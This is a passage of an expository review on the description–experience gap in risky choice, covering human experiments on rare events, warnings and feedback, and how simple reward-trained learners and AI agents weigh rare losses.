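The researchers measured the gap by counting how often each person chose as if overweighting a rare event when offered a choice between a gamble and its expected value in cash. The four experience conditions together scored 9.35 points below description, very close to the average in the meta-analysis. Each change widened the gap a little, but only sampling error had a statistically significant effect on its own, and only when the sample contained too few rare events. With about 40 people in each condition, the experiment could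 easily have missed effects of a few points.

Cubitt and colleagues also had participants compare each gamble with a series of sure amounts and estimated decision weights from the answers. The table shows the median weight on a £16 prize.

| Probability of winning £16 | Description | Full deck with a record | Full deck without a record | Partial sample with too few rare events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
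| 0.025 | 0.096 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.121 | 0.100 | 0.061 | 0.036 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.092 |
| 0.90 | 0.754 | 0.726 | 0.553 | 0.996 |
| 0.95 | 0.628 | 0.702 | 0.832 | 0.997 |
| 0.975 | 0.843 | 0.898 | 0.893 | 0.999 |

In the lower three rows, the rare event is winning nothing, so a weight below the probability of winning means that people overweighted the rare event. People who saw the full deck and kept the record overweighted rare events in every row, as readers did. People whose samples contained too few rare events chose almost as if a 0.9 chance of winning were a certainty.

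The column without a record is harder to interpret. The weight on a 0.025 chance was about a fifth of the weight among readers, a statistically significant difference. The differences at 0.05 and 0.10 fell just short of significance, and the lower three rows showed no clear difference. Cubitt and colleagues compared many pairs of conditions at nine probabilities, so chance could have produced a few significant results. They treat the difference at 0.025 as a sign that memory, or people's distrust of their own memory, may contribute to the gap.

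### Fitted weights and the reversed gap

If people overweight rare events in both conditions but less so after sampling, their choices will still show a gap. *Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the original finding concerned how often people choose an option, whereas later work by economists has focused on the shape of the weighting curve. Studies that fit such curves usually apply them to the frequencies people saw, which removes sampling error from the weights.

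These studies disagree. Wulff and colleagues count 12 analyses that found underweighting of rare events in decisions from experience, 14 that found overweighting, three that found weaker overweighting than in description, one that found nearly accurate weights and two that were inconclusive. Two teams even got opposite results from the same set of experiments by Erev and others. One estimated a curve that overweights rare events, and the other estimated a curve that underweights them. The second team also used its model to explain how people sampled.

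Glöckner, Hilbig, Henninger and Fiedler (2016) report a reversed gap, in which people overweight rare events more after sampling than after reading the odds. They used a weighting curve with two adjustable numbers:

w(p) = d × p^g / (d × p^g + (1 − p)^g)

Here g controls how strongly the curve bends, as in the 1992 version, and d raises or lowers the whole curve. With the estimates that Wulff and colleagues list for the three experiments, an outcome with a probability of 0.1 gets weights of about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.16 in description, and about 0.10, 0.13 and 0.24 in experience. The weight is higher in experience in all three experiments. The typical participant drew about 30 to 40 samples per problem.

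Nearly all of these problems offered two risky options. When the same researchers analysed Erev's data, in which every problem included a safe option, they found the gap in its usual direction, with rare events overweighted less in decisions from experience than in those from description. Wulff and colleagues found a similar split when they fitted curves to their pooled data. Decisions from experience were best described by roughly accurate weights when one option was safe, and by overweighting when both were risky.

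A safe option might matter because people who sample cannot know that it is safe. Klingebiel and Zhu describe how this could mislead an experimenter. Suppose one button has paid 3 every time, and the other has paid mostly 0 and once 32. A participant might choose the first button because they suspect that it also hides a large prize. The experimenter would record this as underweighting the 32, when the participant had overweighted a prize that did not exist. People who read "3 for sure" don't have this suspicion, and neither do people choosing between two buttons that have each shown two outcomes.

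Suspicion of hidden prizes could explain much of the conflict between the studies. Participants in Ungemach and colleagues' experiment did not know what else the buttons might pay, and the gap was large. Participants in the Nottingham experiment knew the prizes, and they showed no significant gap in choices once they had seen the full deck. But suspicion cannot explain Barron and Ursino's result, because their participants had emptied both boxes. Klingebiel and Zhu list further studies in which people saw every outcome. Some found a gap in the usual direction, some found a reversed gap and some found none.

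Klingebiel and Zhu's own experiments add a third condition to the usual two, in which participants read a record of a sample. Other participants either drew that sample themselves or read probabilities equal to its frequencies. Those who drew the sample gave small probabilities the least weight, those who read probabilities gave them the most, and those who read the record fell in between. Part of the gap therefore comes from having a sample instead of known probabilities, and part from drawing the sample oneself.

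### Extreme outcomes

Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found a gap in choices that involved no rare events. Students at the University of Alberta clicked on coloured doors to win or lose points. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 0 or 40 with equal probability. Two more doors took away the same amounts. The students also made the same choices from written descriptions, without seeing the results.

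The 56 students in the analysis gambled more on gains and less on losses when they had learned the odds from the doors than when they had read them. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because each student had seen many outcomes and the risky doors had given the better result about half the time. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with 27 students, that gave no feedback during the test choices, so the pattern does not require the excitement of an immediate win or loss.

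Ludvig and Spetch suggest that people give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes they have experienced, perhaps because they remember those outcomes better. The possible gain of 40 points would then make one risky door more appealing, and the possible loss of 40 would make the other less so. Ludvig and Spetch did not measure memory or emotion, though, and they note that the choices would also fit another explanation, in which the felt value of experienced points rises faster than the number of points.

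A disaster is usually both rare and extreme, so people learning from experience would give it less weight because it is rare but more because it is extreme. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people underweighted rare outcomes less when those outcomes were extreme. The usual finding that people underweight rare events they have experienced may therefore overstate how readily they would ignore a disaster they had lived through.

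### What an analogy can borrow

The effect of missing evidence carries over most easily to trained agents because it does not depend on human psychology. An agent that learns only from its own outcomes has no information about a loss it has never encountered, however it treats the losses it has.

It is much less safe to assume that an agent will discount rare events it has encountered. In people, the size of this tendency varies from study to study, and it sometimes reverses. In the earlier example of the shortcut with the rare 200-point loss, if declining the shortcut earns a certain 0, the agent is choosing between a safe option and a risky one with a very rare loss. The human gap is largest for this kind of choice. But the loss is also by far the most extreme outcome in the record, and people give such outcomes extra weight.

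How the agent receives its record also matters. A language model that reads a list of past payoffs resembles the Nottingham participants who had the cards listed in front of them, or Klingebiel and Zhu's participants who read a sample they had not drawn. The human gap was smaller in those conditions. The sampling studies also give little reason to expect such a model to favour the end of the list, since the last draws had extra influence only when people chose when to stop.

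## Repeated choice with feedback, with and without the written odds

In most of the studies so far, people sampled at no cost and then made one choice. A trained agent is more often in the position of people in Barron and Erev's 2003 experiments, who chose between two unmarked buttons hundreds of times and received a payoff after each press. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) lists the results for four of the problems.

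| Sure option | Gamble (otherwise 0) | Rounds | Share of choices that went to the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 with probability 0.1 | 400 | 28% |
| −3 | −32 with probability 0.1 | 400 | 60% |
| 9 | 10 with probability 0.9 | 200 | 56% |
| −9 | −10 with probability 0.9 | 200 | 37% |

Underweighting rare events fits all four results. The rare event is the 32 or −32 in the first two problems and the 0 in the last two, and each time people leaned towards the option that looks better if the rare event counts for less. Avoiding risk with gains and seeking it with losses could also explain the first two rows, but not the last two, where people gambled more with gains than with losses.

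These tendencies persisted with practice. In the final 100 of the 400 rounds, people chose the gamble 32% of the time in the first problem and 61% of the time in the second. By then the average person had chosen the first problem's gamble about 80 times, enough to see the prize of 32 about eight times. Not knowing about the prize therefore cannot explain much of the result, as it could when people drew seven times and stopped.

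Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, proposes a very simple rule that also predicts the direction of these choices. People pick whichever option more often pays the higher amount, regardless of how much more it pays. A sure 3 beats a 0.1 chance of 32 nine times out of ten, so the rule predicts that people will take the 3. The rule matches the majority choice in all the problems that Blavatskyy checked. In one of them, a 0.25 chance of 3 against a 0.2 chance of 4, each option beats the other 20% of the time, and the choices split 49% to 51%. However, the rule does not explain why so many majorities were only about 60%. Blavatskyy suggests that people had to spend some rounds exploring.

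### Reliance on small samples

Another explanation, the reliance-on-small-samples hypothesis, directly predicts these modest majorities. Under this hypothesis, people may remember many past outcomes, but they choose as if they looked at only a few of them and took the option with the better average.

Suppose someone consults k past outcomes of a gamble whose rare event has probability p. The chance that none of them includes the event is (1 − p)^k, so most samples of this size miss it when

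(1 − p)^k > 0.5

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

Erev notes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that the limit is 13.5 outcomes for an event with a probability of 0.05. The chance of missing the event is 51% for a person who consults 13 outcomes and 49% for one who consults 14. The number of outcomes a person can consult and still miss the event more often than not rises as the event gets rarer, from 6 at a probability of 0.1 to 68 at 0.01 and 692 at 0.001.

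We can test the hypothesis on the four problems above by assuming that everyone consults five outcomes. Then 59% of samples contain no rare event and 41% contain at least one. The gamble looks better than a sure loss of 3 unless the sample includes at least one −32, so people should choose it 59% of the time. The same reasoning predicts 41%, 59%, 59% and 41% for the four rows of the table, where the actual results are 28%, 60%, 56% and 37%. Using the same sample size for every problem therefore predicts three of the results to within four points but misses the first by 13.

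Drawing more outcomes can fix the sampling error discussed earlier, in which a person has drawn only seven. It does not help a person who has seen 400 outcomes but consults only five, because those five would be no more likely to include the rare event after another 400 draws.

Under the hypothesis, people can also have a good idea of how common an event is and still choose as if it were rarer. Barron and Yechiam give a fuller account of the experiment in which 24 students, on average, overestimated the chance of losing 20 points but gambled anyway. Fifteen of the students did both, so the averages did not come only from combining one group that overestimated the loss with another that ignored it. The students' beliefs still had some effect, since in most rounds those who gave higher estimates gambled less.

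### The wavy recency effect

People might consult only a few outcomes because they forget the older ones. If so, a large loss should affect their choices most right after it happens, and less as time passes. Erev describes data from 128 people who made 100 choices between a sure 0 and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. After each choice, they saw the payoffs of both options. To measure the effect of the rare outcome, the analysis compared how often people gambled in the rounds after a large gain with how often they gambled in the rounds after a large loss.

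The effect of a rare outcome on later choices fell and then rose again. People were least likely to respond sensibly (gambling after a rare gain or holding back after a rare loss) about three rounds later, and most likely to do so 11 to 16 rounds later. Simple forgetting cannot produce a second, higher peak after more than ten rounds.

To explain the wave, Erev proposes that people look for past moments that resemble the present one, judging resemblance partly by the sequence of recent payoffs, and choose what worked best then. For example, a person might choose repeatedly between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. In round 64, the person compares the last three payoffs with the 60 earlier runs of three. If the last three were all gains, about 44 earlier rounds followed the same sequence (60 × 0.9³ ≈ 43.7). If one of the three was a loss, fewer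 than five did.

A person who consults so few past cases will probably find no loss among them. With five cases, the gamble looks good only if none was a loss, which happens 59% of the time (0.9^5). A recent loss makes the present situation look unusual, so fewer past cases resemble it, and those few are less likely to include a loss. Erev calculates that the average over the similar cases favours the gamble about 60% of the time when a loss is among the last three payoffs, and 49.5% of the time when it is not.

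This works poorly for a gamble with fixed odds but well when payoffs follow a pattern. Erev asks the reader to imagine a button that pays −1, −1, −1, +2 in a repeating cycle, next to one that always pays 0. After 15 rounds the first button has averaged −0.4, yet most people would correctly press it in round 16. They would be relying on only the three past rounds that came after three −1s in a row, all of which paid +2.

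The similarity rule does not account for the whole curve. Its predictions are almost the same one, two and three rounds after a loss, so it doesn't explain why the low point comes at three. It also doesn't fit Barron and Yechiam's finding that students gambled 56% of the time right after a loss and 77% of the time right after a 0. The students gambled less right after a loss even though they thought another loss was less likely then. In the second half, they put its chance at 18% right after a loss and 28% otherwise. Barron and Yechiam report that people who had just lived through a suicide bombing likewise believed the risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously.

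### A myopic minority or random memories

The apparent neglect of rare events in group averages may come from a few participants who react only to the last payoff, while most use their experience well. Spektor and Wulff argued for this explanation in 2021. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi replied in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (2022) with an analysis of the same data.

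The data came from 246 online workers who chose among three keys for 100 rounds at a time. In one version, the safe key paid 0.6, a second key paid 1.2 but lost 20 in 3% of rounds, and a third paid 1.5 but lost 20 in 6% of rounds. The average payoffs per round were 0.6, 0.56 and 0.21, yet most people preferred the third key to the safe one. The second key paid 1.6 in another version, and the experimenters had lowered its payoff with a "tax". Raising the tax was meant to move people towards safety, but it drove many of them to the most dangerous key, and the rate of large losses rose from 2.6% to 3.8%.

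Spektor and Wulff assumed that people keep a running value for each key, like the one proposed for the 2004 data, except that the latest payoff always gets the same weight, α. They also allowed for some random choices. They estimated α separately for each person. About 32% had values between 0.85 and 1, so their choices depended almost entirely on the last payoff. Most of the others had values close to 0, so they averaged over many rounds. On this reading, the reckless choices come from the minority who rely on the last payoff.

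Erev and colleagues kept the random choices but replaced the running value with the average of a few past rounds picked at random. They fitted both models to each person's choices under some tax levels and used them to predict the same person's choices under another level. The random-sampling model predicted better for 157 of the 246 people (64%). It also better matched how strongly people responded to the last round. People were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a key if it had just given the best payoff. The random-sampling model gave the same median figure, and the running-value model gave 41 points.

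Part of this advantage may come from both models leaving out people's tendency to repeat their previous choice. People did so about 80% of the time, much more often than either model predicted. Erev and colleagues show with simulated players that this habit distorts the running-value model's estimates far more than the sampling model's. The gap between the models might therefore be smaller if both included the habit. The running-value model also still predicted better for about a third of people, so some of them may well be myopic. But Erev, Ert and colleagues (2023), in *Contradictory Deviations From Maximization*, found that treating the number of consulted experiences as a fixed personal trait made predictions worse, which is evidence against a stable myopic type.

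The two accounts differ in how long a large loss can affect choices. If α is 0.85, the loss has 85% of the weight in a key's value right after it happens, 13% one payoff later and 2% after another. Someone who draws ten memories at random from 99 rounds has about a 10% chance of including any given loss, however long ago it happened. That person will usually overlook an old loss but can still recall it. An agent that stores only a running value for each action has no separate memory of the loss.

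### Adding the written odds

In all these experiments people had to discover the odds. In many real decisions, people have both a description of the odds and their own experience, as when a driver knows the accident statistics and has also driven for years. The description–experience gap suggests that the two will push choices in opposite directions, so it matters which has more influence.

In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues gave people a full written description of two options and had them choose between them 25 times. People saw no results for the first five choices, but from the sixth on they saw what both options had paid. In one problem, the options were a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which have the same expected value. People chose the gamble 49% of the time before feedback and 65% of the time after five rounds with feedback, although the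 odds were still displayed.

Choices in the loss problem were split almost evenly at the start, so there was little overweighting for feedback to reverse. In Kahneman and Tversky's original version, which offered a sure loss of 5 or a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, only 20% gambled. Still, the gain version also suggests that feedback reduced the weight people gave to the rare outcome. By the last five rounds, they chose a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20 over a sure 1 only 29% of the time. If feedback had just made people more willing to take risks, they would have gambled more on that problem too.

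The outcomes people saw were also a misleading sample. When a loss has a 1-in-20 chance in each round, 77% of people see no loss in the first five rounds of feedback, and 46% see none in the first 15. These people did know that the loss existed, unlike those who never drew the 32 in the 2004 experiment. But the result combines people who discounted a loss they had experienced with people who let a run of safe outcomes outweigh a loss they had only read about.

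Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011), in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, compared people who had only a description, people who had only outcomes and people who had both. Those with both behaved like those who had only outcomes. If a description and the outcomes carry the same information, adding the description seems to change little. However, according to *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* (2018), the effect of a description depends on the complexity of the task, though it does not simply rise or fall with complexity.

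### Expecting to see the result

*Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments on 540 people that challenge the natural explanation for these findings, which is that people learn from the outcomes and stop consulting the text. In the main design, participants read the exact odds of a gamble, along with a sure amount, and chose between the two ten times in a row. They saw the results in only half of the blocks.

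People gambled more in the blocks with feedback, whether or not the gamble was the better option. The timing of this difference matters for the learning account. When the experimenters announced at the start of a block whether there would be feedback, people who expected it gambled more from the first round, before seeing any results. Without the announcement, the difference appeared only in the second or third round, once people had found out whether they were getting feedback. The difference was also about the same size whether the first result had been good or bad.

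Nasioulas and colleagues propose two motives for the increase in gambling. When people see only the result of the option they choose, they may gamble out of curiosity, since they already know what the sure option will give. In this condition, the increase was about the same for gambles that paid off 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. When people see both results, they may want to avoid learning that the other option did better. Here the increase was larger for gambles that usually pay off. The same wish would favour the 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 over the sure loss of 1, because the gamble turns out better in 19 rounds out of 20. Some of the shift that Erev and colleagues found in 2017 might therefore have happened even if nobody had learned anything from the outcomes.

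People were also less likely to repeat a gamble after it had paid off than after it had paid nothing, especially when the win was rare, which conflicts with simple learning from reward. Nasioulas and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2017 data and regard it as evidence against any learning from feedback, but the similarity-based account is a theory of learning and also predicts a drop in gambling soon after a rare win. Blocks of ten rounds also leave little time for slower learning, and most of the experiments involved only gains. The first-round effect is still hard to dismiss, so a change in behaviour after feedback begins does not by itself show that the outcomes caused it.

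### Warnings that arrive after safe experience

A warning is the closest kind of description to a stake claim, since it describes a rare disaster and is meant to change what people do. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether a warning works less well on people who have already taken the risk without harm. Participants chose 100 times between a button that paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half read a warning with the exact odds at the start, and the other half read it after 50 rounds, with a note that it had been true all along.

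By round 51, everyone had read the same warning, and in the second experiment everyone had also seen the same 50 results from both buttons. In the remaining rounds, people who had read the warning late took the risk 80% of the time, compared with 53% for those who had read it early. The order of the warning and the results would not have affected the choices of someone who combined the evidence correctly.

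That comparison left out the few people who saw the $15 loss. In a third experiment, the loss would be charged only at the end, so nobody saw it while choosing and nobody had to be excluded. The figures were 71% and 46%. In the first experiment, which showed people only the result of the button they pressed, the difference was 19 points and fell just short of statistical significance.

Habit explains part of the difference. People who were warned late had already spent 50 rounds pressing the risky button, and people tend to repeat what they have been doing. Barron and colleagues estimate that the direct effect of these different starting habits faded quickly and accounted for 10% to 30% of the difference. They attribute the rest to people giving more weight to an early warning.

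In a fourth experiment, however, participants spent the first 50 rounds watching results from both buttons and could not choose. The timing of the warning made no reliable difference, and even people who had read it at the start took the risk 77% of the time. An early warning seems to keep its effect if people act on it straight away, but to lose much of it if they first watch 50 safe results.

This doesn't make the late group irrational, because the risky button paid about 11.5 cents a press on average, more than the safe one, and people who ignored the warning therefore earned more in expectation. But they chose differently from people who have only the description. When Barron and colleagues fully described both buttons to a new group and asked them to commit to one for 100 plays, only 28% picked the risky one.

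The pattern also appears outside the laboratory, though the evidence is less clear. After US regulators put a severe warning on the stomach drug cisapride in 1995, use fell by 17% among new patients and rose by 2% among repeat users. Repeat users may have differed from new ones in many ways, including how much the drug helped them.

### One option in words and the other in samples

In these studies, the description and the outcomes concerned the same options. But an agent may have to choose between a familiar action with a long record and a new one that someone has only described. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur studied this situation in two experiments, with 219 and 248 people, in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* (2025). In the mixed condition, participants read the odds of one gamble and sampled the other as often as they liked,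 without payment, before choosing.

Participants showed no reliable preference for either source, and they did not weight rare events differently in the described and sampled gambles. In the first experiment, choices were consistent with overweighting 51% of the time when the rarest event was in the described gamble and 53% of the time when it was in the sampled one. In the second experiment, it was 53% for both.

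When both gambles came in the same format, the gap between formats was reversed, as Glöckner and colleagues had reported. In the curves fitted to the first experiment, a 0.1 chance had a weight of about 0.14 when people read about both gambles and 0.18 when they sampled both. When people read about one gamble and sampled the other, a single curve fitted both, with a weight of about 0.16. Tiede and colleagues conclude that people settle on a common way of judging the two options so that they can compare them.

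Participants sampled freely rather than making repeated choices with payoffs, and they sampled a lot. In the mixed condition of the first experiment, the typical participant drew 19 times from the sampled gamble. When Tiede and colleagues simulated fewer draws, the difference between a described and a sampled rare event grew from 1.5 points with 20 draws to 4.9 with five. The finding of no bias therefore applies to people who have a fair amount of evidence about the option they have tried.

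### Stake claims that meet a record of outcomes

If agents behave like people, a description influences them most before they have seen any outcomes. An agent that gave way to a claim about the stakes in a single test might resist the same claim after 50 uneventful rounds. If so, a test that presents each claim once would overstate how much the claim influences the agent over long use.

Whether the fading is reasonable depends on the probability stated in the claim. Suppose an agent initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, then takes the action it warns about 50 times without harm. If the claim was that the action causes a disaster one time in 20, the agent should now give it a probability of about 7%, because a true claim would have produced 50 safe outcomes only 8% of the time. If the claim was one time in 1,000, the probability should fall only to 49%. The people who received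 the late warning were in the second situation. Their 50 safe presses were almost no evidence against a 1-in-1,000 risk of loss, yet the warning influenced them much less than it did the others.

An agent that behaved the same way would become harder to exploit with invented dangers but slower to heed real ones. Its outcomes would not distinguish real dangers from invented ones until a disaster happened.

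Many claims about stakes are never tested against outcomes. Bostrom's mugger makes a single offer, asking for Pascal's wallet now and promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days later. Pascal cannot repeat the choice 50 times to see how often muggers keep that promise, so the fading that these experiments found would come too late to protect him.

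## A simple reward-trained learner facing a rare loss

Psychologists have to infer from people's choices how much a past loss still counts. With an artificial learner, the programmer writes the rule, so anyone can calculate how long a loss will affect its choices. One of the simplest rules keeps an estimated value for each option and adjusts it after every payoff:

Q ← Q + a(r − Q)

Here Q is the estimate, r is the latest payoff and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If Q is 0 and a is 0.2, a payoff of 1 moves the estimate to 0.2. Spektor and Wulff assumed this running value, in which the latest payoff always has the same weight. The learner in the examples below takes the option with the higher estimate.

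### How quickly a loss fades

Suppose a safe option always yields 0, while a risky one yields 1 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise. The risky option has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the safe option is slightly better. The learner has a learning rate of 0.2 and full feedback, so it updates its estimate of the risky option in every round.

After a long run of good payoffs, the estimate for the risky option is close to 1. A loss then changes it to

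1 + 0.2 × (−20 − 1) = −3.2

and the learner switches to the safe option. Each good payoff that follows closes a fifth of the distance between the estimate and 1. The estimate rises to −2.36, −1.69, −1.15, −0.72, −0.38, −0.10 and, after the seventh good payoff, 0.12. The learner then returns to the risky option and stays there until the next loss.

The learner therefore prefers the risky option only if none of the last seven payoffs was a loss, and the probability of that is 0.95^7, or about 70%. When two losses come close together, the estimate takes longer to recover, so the learner prefers the risky option in about 68% of rounds. It does so even though that option is worse, much as if it relied on only a few past outcomes.

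Over many rounds, the learner's estimate averages −0.05, which is exactly right. But the estimate is far too low for a few rounds after each loss and somewhat too high most of the time, and the learner chooses based only on whether the estimate is above or below 0.

A larger loss makes little difference to how often this learner prefers the shortcut described earlier. That shortcut gains 1 point in most runs but loses 200 in one run out of 100. The learner avoids it for 17 runs after a loss, so it prefers the shortcut about 84% of the time. If the loss were 2,000 points, the shortcut would lose about 19 points per run on average instead of about 1, but the learner would avoid it for only 27 runs and would still prefer it about 76% of the time. The learner needs only ten more runs to recover from a loss ten times as large because its estimate closes a fifth of the remaining distance in every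 run.

### Smaller learning rates

With a smaller learning rate, each loss moves the estimate less but affects it for longer, so the estimate reflects more of the record. In the long run, the variance of the estimate is a/(2 − a) times the variance of a single payoff. In the first example, the variance of a single payoff is 0.05 × 0.95 × 21², or about 20.9.

| Learning rate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Rounds in which the learner prefers the risky option |
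|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.53 | about 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | about 46% |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | about 32% |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | about 6% |

As the learning rate shrinks, the estimate settles on the true average and the preference for the worse option disappears. The rate has to be very small here because the average is only 0.05 below 0, while the two possible payoffs are 21 points apart. Learning is then slow. At a rate of 0.0001, the starting estimate keeps more than a third of its weight after 10,000 rounds.

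The learning rate can also fall as outcomes accumulate. If it is 1/s for the sth outcome, the estimate equals the average of all outcomes so far, as Haines, Kvam and Turner note in *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making* (2023). Even a learner that averages perfectly has a 44% chance of preferring the risky option after 100 rounds, because that is the chance of having seen fewer than five losses. This is sampling error, which only more outcomes can reduce.

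### The hot stove effect

The learner has had full feedback so far, but reward training usually gives only partial feedback. With partial feedback, the first loss lowers the learner's estimate for the risky option to −3.2 or below. The learner then switches to the safe option and never receives another payoff from the risky one that could correct the estimate.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one. A learner that repeats what has worked will discover when it has overestimated an option, because it keeps choosing that option, but not when it has underestimated one.

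In the first example, the learner happens to be right to avoid the risky option. If the loss were 10 points instead of 20, the risky option would be worth 0.45 points per round on average, but the first loss would still push the estimate below 0, and the learner would never choose the better option again. With full feedback, it would prefer that option about 79% of the time.

Most reward-trained learners explore, meaning they sometimes take an option they do not prefer. Suppose the learner in the first example tries the risky option in 5% of the rounds in which it prefers the safe one. It then needs about 140 rounds, instead of seven, to collect seven payoffs from the risky option. The share of rounds in which it prefers the risky option falls from 68% to about 9%, with the same odds and learning rate.

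Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains when a learner takes a disliked option less often rather than avoiding it completely. Most learners that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also end up underestimating an option's value. According to Denrell and March, slower learning weakens the effect but also makes a learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

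In people, the hot stove effect can work against the underweighting of rare events. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students in Kyoto make 400 choices in each of three problems from Barron and Erev's 2003 experiments, seeing only the payoffs they obtained. When offered a sure 3 or a 0.8 chance of 4, the students gambled 48% of the time, compared with 63% in the original experiment. Underweighting the rare 0 favours the gamble, while the hot stove effect favours the sure 3. Fujikawa concludes that the two roughly cancelled out. When the gamble was a 0.1 chance of 32, both tendencies favoured the sure 3, and the students gambled only 22% of the time, compared with 28% in the original.

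The result may differ from the original partly because the students were different. Eight of the 42 chose the 0.8 gamble in fewer than 5% of rounds. Three of them tried it once and never again, which fits the hot stove effect, but two never tried it, so they must have had another reason for avoiding it.

Neural networks can get stuck in a similar way. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained six types of network to find an invisible path across a grid. The networks succeeded in 6% to 20% of test episodes. When each step off the path carried a penalty of 1/128 of the reward for success, all six success rates fell to zero, although the best route was unchanged and incurred no penalty. Adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar states brought the success rates of the five networks with memory back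 up to between 17% and 58%. This is evidence that penalties can stop a network from exploring, but it does not show how networks weigh rare losses, because the penalties were small and frequent.

### Learning rates fitted to people

Haines and colleagues use the same kind of update to explain the human gap. Their model applies prospect theory in the same way to stated odds and to sampled gambles, so any difference has to come from learning. For sampled gambles, the model estimates the probability of each outcome with the update above, where r is 1 if the outcome came up and 0 otherwise. An outcome that never comes up has an estimated probability of 0. The model uses separate learning rates for draws that are better than expected and draws that are worse.

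The data came from a 2016 study by Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig, in which 104 people chose between gambles in 114 problems. Each person faced every problem twice, once with the odds stated and once after sampling freely, in sessions at least a week apart. When sampling, they drew an average of 21 times per problem.

Across all the problems, the learning model predicted choices better than every version of prospect theory that assumed perfect memory, including one with 12 adjustable parameters per person that allowed everything about how people value gambles to differ between the two formats. It also predicted better than a model in which the memory of each draw fades with time. The fitted learning rates were about 0.22 after good surprises and 0.40 after bad ones, and the fitted weights overweighted rare events in both formats.

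These rates have a curious implication for rare losses. If a gamble has one good outcome and a loss with probability p, the model's estimate of that probability averages

0.40p / (0.40p + 0.22(1 − p))

in the long run. For a 5% chance of a loss, this is 8.7%, so the model overestimates the danger on average. But the estimate jumps after each loss and then fades, and it is below 5% about 62% of the time. A person who learned this way could overestimate a rare loss on average and still underestimate it in most rounds. For a 5% chance of a gain, the average estimate is only 2.8%.

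The model could also explain why the earlier studies found conflicting weighting curves. Haines and colleagues simulated people who had the same weights in both formats but learned at different rates from good and bad surprises. They then analysed the simulated choices in the usual way, using the frequencies each person had seen. The analysis often found different weights for description and experience, although there was no difference. Rare events could appear more or less overweighted in experience than in description, depending on the learning rates, the number of draws and whether one option was safe.

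These learning rates imply that the latest draw determines between a fifth and two fifths of the estimate, which is hard to reconcile with some human evidence. The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues found that recent draws had only slightly more influence than earlier ones, and only when people chose when to stop sampling, as the participants here did. Haines and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not predict how people sample, so the decision to stop may account for some of the apparent weight on recent draws. The students in Barron and Yechiam's study also thought a loss was less likely right after they had suffered one, whereas the model's update predicts the opposite. The learning model may predict choices well without describing how people make them.

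### Experiments with trained agents

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with reward-trained agents in matching mazes. A robot chased the mice and blew air at them when it caught them. The agents faced a simulated predator and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. The agents took direct routes that brought them close to the predator, while the mice often kept to the walls and paused before crossing open space. The mice avoided the predator after being caught once, but the agents typically had to be caught several times before they learned to avoid it.

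The agents may simply have learned what their rewards favoured, although their behaviour looks like an under-response to losses. They reached the goal uncaught in only about 80% of runs, so capture was not rare. The penalty was also no larger than the reward, which gave them much less reason for caution than a mouse has.

Reward-trained agents can also learn caution. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied an agent that is permanently ruined if its points run out. In one example, a safe move adds 1 point, while a risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The risky move gains 5.1 points on average, but the best policy is to play safe with 30 points or fewer, when a single loss would mean ruin. A simple learner with no knowledge of the odds came close to the correct long-run values in games of this kind,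 with a correlation of 0.98. However, the risky move in Chen's example loses 35% of the time, so a learner would have had many losses to learn from.

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) varied the rarity of a gain rather than a loss, training agents on a navigation task in which a shortcut was sometimes open. Agents that found it open in 10% of training episodes used it about half the time by the end of training, while those that found it open in 30% or more nearly always used it. None of these experiments varied the rarity of a loss while keeping the expected loss the same, which would be the most direct test of underweighting in a trained network.

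### How training differs from human experience

A person experiences each loss once, but many training systems store past outcomes in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so a single loss can contribute to many updates. Each update can also average over many outcomes. If the learner in the first example kept the same learning rate but moved its estimate towards the average of 256 outcomes from a large buffer, rather than towards a single outcome, it would prefer the risky option about 30% of the time instead of 68%.

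Random sampling still picks rare events rarely, and new data eventually overwrites them. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, therefore sampled unusual stretches of behaviour more often. In a task where an arm had to push an object around an obstacle, this raised success in the rare situation from 0.49 to 0.69. Labelling the rare cases by hand gave 0.74.

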